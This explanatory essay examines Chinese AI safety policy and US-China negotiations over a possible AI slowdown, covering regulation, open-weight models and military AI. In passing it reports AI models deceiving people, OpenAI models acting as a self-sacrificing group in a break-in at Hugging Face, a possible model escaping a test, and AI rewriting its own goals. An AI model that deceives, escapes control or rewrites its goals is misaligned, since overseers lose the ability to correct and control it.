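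According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version of the rules on companion chatbots forbids companies to offer virtual partners or family members to minors, but drops requirements that the industry would have struggled to meet. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

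If Sheehan is right, China could move quickly once its leaders decided to. Regulators already make companies test their models before launch, so they could add questions about biological weapons to those tests without creating a new agency. Testing for loss of control would require a bigger change, because the tests would have to cover models that companies have not yet offered to the public.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a binding test for catastrophic risk in China. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but placed no new binding duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Chinese officials say they are speeding up work on AI legislation, but the AI laws under discussion in October were drafts written by experts.

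TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the committee's priorities for the year. They include agent safety and better guardrails, which could lead to such tests. They also include grading applications and protecting personal data.

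China has been slower to regulate loss of control than content. It had final rules for chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release, but more than two years after TC260 first described AI competing with humans for control, developers still face no compulsory test for that risk. Part of the reason is technical, since listing forbidden topics is much easier than finding out whether a model would resist its operators. The leaders' advisers may also see little urgency. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority did so because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

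### What the companies promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluator METR, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. These include companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese company. According to the Carnegie paper, the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 closely resembled the Seoul commitments. Judging by Anthropic's count of published safety evaluations, few of these companies seem to have published much that would let the public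 check whether they are keeping the pledge.

American companies have published more, but their promises are not firm either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. It also urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

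Chinese companies have recently taken some precautions without publishing thresholds. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. *AI Safety in China*, a series of briefings from Concordia AI, reports these developments. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that studies and advises on AI risk, and it is the best-known English-language source on Chinese AI safety.

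Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, takes the optimistic view. He wrote an article in *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he discussed how the two countries could cooperate through shared red lines, common methods of managing risk and joint preparation for emergencies. Concordia has also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework like the one Zhipu promised. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while one that stays below it can go into routine use.

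Chinese research offers some support for Tse's view. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In July, Concordia published a new edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China*.

Concordia's risk monitor has produced less comforting results. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how the project began in 2025, tracking models from 15 developers in China and abroad for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching a new version of the monitor in Shanghai on 19 July, it reported that the monitor's risk indices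 had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends show that more research has not yet made models safer against loss of control, the danger on which the case for the Party as an ally depends. The monitor also covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its results are not evidence that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones.

### Adoption and the pursuit of AGI

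The state asks little of developers on catastrophic risk, but it pushes hard for the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the AI+ Initiative, under which adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation.

Local officials had begun competing to carry out the policy before those targets existed. Liaoning Province, in the north-eastern industrial belt, aimed for a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Doctors, hotel chains and officials searching for missing people started using DeepSeek's models. The Carnegie paper likens the early AI+ policy to a "policy meme", a slogan that gives officials and companies a general direction without exact instructions.

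These are targets for spreading AI, and a country could meet them with models well short of AGI. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore disrupt China's plans less than those of a government whose whole strategy depended on AGI, because hospitals and factories could go on adopting existing models. This is probably the best argument from domestic policy that Beijing could accept a slowdown.

There is also some evidence that the state is pushing for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. In 2025 the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's potential investors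 and told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The government clearly considers DeepSeek strategically valuable, but it would guard a maker of advanced chips or jet engines just as closely.

Spending is a better guide to China's AI goals than terminology. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and state-owned companies and local governments stepped in mainly to deploy DeepSeek's models. Duplicating the most expensive research in every province would make no economic sense. The spending looks more like a campaign to modernise the economy than a crash programme to build superintelligence.

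Beijing may not be leading a race to AGI, but it allows its more ambitious laboratories to pursue it. DeepSeek is trying to build AGI, and Zhipu plans to develop a model that trains itself. TC260 has asked people to be alert to this kind of self-improvement, but the 2023 Measures do not require Zhipu to get permission before attempting it in-house.

### Open-weight models

Beijing encourages companies to release open-weight models. Its 2021 five-year plan made open-source code a priority, on the grounds that sharing speeds up technological progress, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Companies also have their own reasons for choosing open or closed models. Technicians at Moonshot said their research team favoured open releases because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

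On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day, in the speech where he warned about loss of control, Xi urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

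In its 2025 framework, TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy that analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called unsatisfying. The 2026 edition adds that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its maker cannot repair every copy.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring China large and immediate benefits. Free models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may win goodwill while American companies keep their models closed. Open releases also broaden the market for Chinese chips and carry Chinese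 technical standards to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

Officials could reasonably think that current models are safe enough to release but that future ones will not be. The Jamestown article suggests that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for models that pose different risks. China also introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, though Concordia did not expect them to end open releases. A tier that kept the most dangerous models closed would be a real limit, and it would bind Chinese companies first. Until such a tier exists, the Party is accepting an irreversible risk in return for commercial and diplomatic influence.

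### When the Party tightens control

In the Carnegie paper, Scott Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy changes because Beijing uses technology to drive growth when it thinks China is behind and reasserts control when it thinks China is strong.

From 2017 to early 2020, China invested heavily in AI and regulated it lightly. Its companies then came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, and economic growth reached 8.4% in 2021. The country's leaders were confident in this period, and the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, all but destroyed the private tutoring industry and wrote its first rules for recommendation algorithms. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended that confidence. With growth down to about 3% and youth unemployment soon above 21%, the leaders softened the generative AI rules and gave more influence over AI policy to the National Development and Reform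 Commission, the economic planning agency.

After DeepSeek's success in 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control in the treatment of DeepSeek's staff, the compulsory labelling of AI-generated content and plans for a state-run digital identity system. With the economy still weak, they did not predict how far the tightening would go. Their theory rests on a few policy shifts, and until 2025 technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so nobody can yet tell which matters more.

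The Party's treatment of the tutoring companies shows that it will sacrifice a profitable industry for political reasons, so the economic cost of an AI slowdown would not rule one out. But in its confident periods the Party has mostly tightened its control over information and powerful companies, and has left the capabilities of AI models alone. When it felt that China was falling behind, it loosened even the controls it cared about most. If that pattern holds, Beijing would find a limit on AI easiest to keep while Chinese and American models were roughly level, and would be most tempted to abandon it if the Americans pulled ahead.

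## How Beijing responds when others propose limits

When Thompson talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, that it can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The last claim contradicts the fourth premise, that China's leaders would rather accept limits that also bind China than race. Beijing's reactions to real proposals are a natural test of this disagreement, but the best-known proposal so far is an imperfect test because it came with terms that no Chinese government would have liked.

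### Amodei's slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei's first reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about that summer, and progress had become drastically faster. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models had acted like a fanatically devoted group, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

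He saw little value in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believed that studying them for even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Companies could keep training models throughout.

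In a hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei's passages on China. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If they slowed further, projects associated with the Party would overtake them, take the risks the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In a later television interview, he said the only treaty he thought the two countries could probably sign was one against using AI to make biological weapons.

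Beijing responded within two days. On 13 September the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script" that posed as a voice of reason. The next day Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reported that he also wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. Neither remark addresses whether AI is advancing too fast.

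A third reply, from China's commerce ministry, may not have been about the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation days before the essay appeared.

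The Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed had a reasonable complaint about the essay's logic. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

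Later events went against Ma's prediction. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the training of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported both delays without hostile comment in *Two AI Giants Call for Slower AI Development on the Same Day* (2026). Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is short, but it weakens the charge of pure hypocrisy.

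Even Global Times reporters conceded, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), that legitimate safety concerns require global discussion. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted the view that no winner can escape AI's risks, which is close to Max Tegmark's idea of a suicide race. But the newspaper used the argument to criticise Washington and did not ask China to give anything up.

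### Scepticism in China's AI community

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang looked beyond official statements and found more scepticism than outright rejection. Many Chinese sceptics distrusted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in a slowdown as one response, but Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community does not embrace the idea.

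They also found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China. Events earlier in the summer support this. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Some mainstream Chinese media covered their statements, but the government did not respond. It responded in September, when the proposal came with chip controls and a warning about the Party. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei's essay drew more attention and official silence does not imply approval. Still, if the government objected to the very idea of a slowdown, it could have attacked it in July.

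Chinese engineers also distrust Anthropic. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within a year. He keeps working because other companies would end his career anyway, and says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. So he would be reluctant to let Anthropic lead the race, even though he regards it as self-destructive.

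Senior Chinese scientists gave a more precise answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *Experts and Scholars Gather in Hong Kong to Discuss Global AI Governance* (Xie, 2026) lists the hosts as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his essay. Its principles for AI legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

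Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". But *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace of AI. He also called for compulsory incident reporting, and cited aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation.

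So Gao rejected a slowdown but accepted something like a red line. His line overlaps with Amodei's speed limit, since an AI that rewrites its own goals is an extreme case of an AI that rebuilds itself. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, pointed out that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. If they don't, the only way to avoid crossing it is to approach it slowly and test often, which starts to look like the slowdown Gao rejected.

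### An offer on equal terms

Under Amodei's plan, China would have had to negotiate from a weaker position. The Party would have objected to this whether it badly wanted mutual limits or was determined to race, so we can learn almost nothing from Beijing's reply about which is true.

An offer that set the same ceiling and inspections for the United States and China would be more revealing. Altman has called for a deal between the two countries, which is closer to such an offer. On 30 November OpenAI also proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise over time, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. But Altman can't commit the American government to anything.

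In September, US President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, as Lee reported. Meanwhile, the Global Times was telling its readers that the same efforts were a plot to contain China. Because Trump was opposed, Beijing never had to decide whether to accept a slowdown that bound both countries.

China has not made an offer of this kind either. It has readily signed general statements, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023 and, in February 2025, the Paris summit's statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. But he has not proposed a limit on AI capabilities, although he was free to draft one that suited China. This omission is better evidence against the fourth premise than the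 "fearmongering" remark.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. They did not hold a second round before Joe Biden left office.

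Trump and Xi revived the subject at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Afterward, the two countries agreed to establish a governmental dialogue on AI, according to Sheehan. The agreement did not restrict either country's developers.

The Washington summit in September produced more detail, most of it from the American side. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" loosely for advanced AI, so the two governments may not have discussed machines far beyond human ability. Xi said publicly that AI must stay under human control. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China, by his account, felt the same. Neither government agreed to slow AI development.

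The incident channel could be useful, but the governments have not explained what counts as an incident. It's unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no foreign state, or whether Beijing would have to report a Chinese model that escaped from a test. Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

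A communication channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both governments would need to treat an AI emergency as a reason to talk, even during a political dispute.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though he had denounced guardrails two months earlier. He did not say what the guardrails would forbid. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes. According to Catherine Thorbecke, China's account does say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

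The dialogue may have stalled. Kanchwala reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The White House had promised a meeting by November, so Beijing and Washington seem to have missed their only deadline. The public record doesn't show which of them was responsible.

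### Military AI

Military limits are a harder test of Beijing than limits on chatbots, because a country that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war. In the clearest agreement so far, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither was planning to hand that decision to a machine and the statement has no means of verification. The Party also has its own reason to accept this limit, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would weaken its command of China's armed forces, which it has insisted on since Mao's time.

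In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a much broader agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This would rule out many of the autonomous drones that both armies want if it covers every decision to fire, but it would change very little if a general's approval of a whole operation is enough. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so for now the only evidence for it is one American official's account.

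China's diplomacy on autonomous weapons shows how it handles this sort of ambiguity. In April 2018 its delegation told a UN meeting in Geneva that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the ban would not have covered developing them. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon was also narrow, covering only those that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would remain legal.

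This definition closely fits the Party's interests because it bans machines that nobody can stop but allows those that would help China fight. A Party concerned above all with its own power could sincerely support this ban and still build autonomous weapons as fast as it could.

China's votes have been cautious. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four, China was one of 11 countries that abstained, while the United States voted in favour. In late 2025, the United States voted against that year's resolution on the subject, and China abstained again.

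The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) followed a similar course. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. None of these texts was legally binding.

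China therefore has not led on military limits, but since 2025 the United States has been at least as reluctant. China declined the Seoul blueprint, but two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the statement on nuclear weapons. He may prefer to make such commitments directly to an American president rather than at conferences that American allies organise. That would favour a bilateral deal, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

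### Safety in parallel

Sheehan doubts that the United States and China can make binding agreements now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators, and they could share their methods.

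Such exchanges are risky because a test for a dangerous ability can help people build that ability. Sheehan would judge each technique by whether it improves safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

The talks would also show each government how well the other understands the problem. If a Chinese official said that China was testing for loss of control, American officials could not simply believe it, but they could ask how the tests worked, and the answer would often show whether anyone had thought seriously about them. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

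The approach has the advantage that it can outlast a diplomatic dispute. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend an AI dialogue at any time. If Chinese laboratories had adopted better tests for their own benefit, they would have no reason to drop them when the talks stopped.

Sheehan insists that the United States must not let China trade more safety for looser chip controls. Making advanced AI safe is a problem that keeps changing, and he thinks a government that worked on it only as a concession would do it badly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want from the talks, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

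His advice suits tests and safeguards, because they protect the country that adopts them even if its rival does nothing. It suits a slowdown less well, because a country that slows down alone falls behind. China would therefore want at least an American slowdown that it could verify in exchange. It would probably ask about chips too, since a cap on AI development would be hard to present as equal if one country controlled the other's supply of computing power. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.
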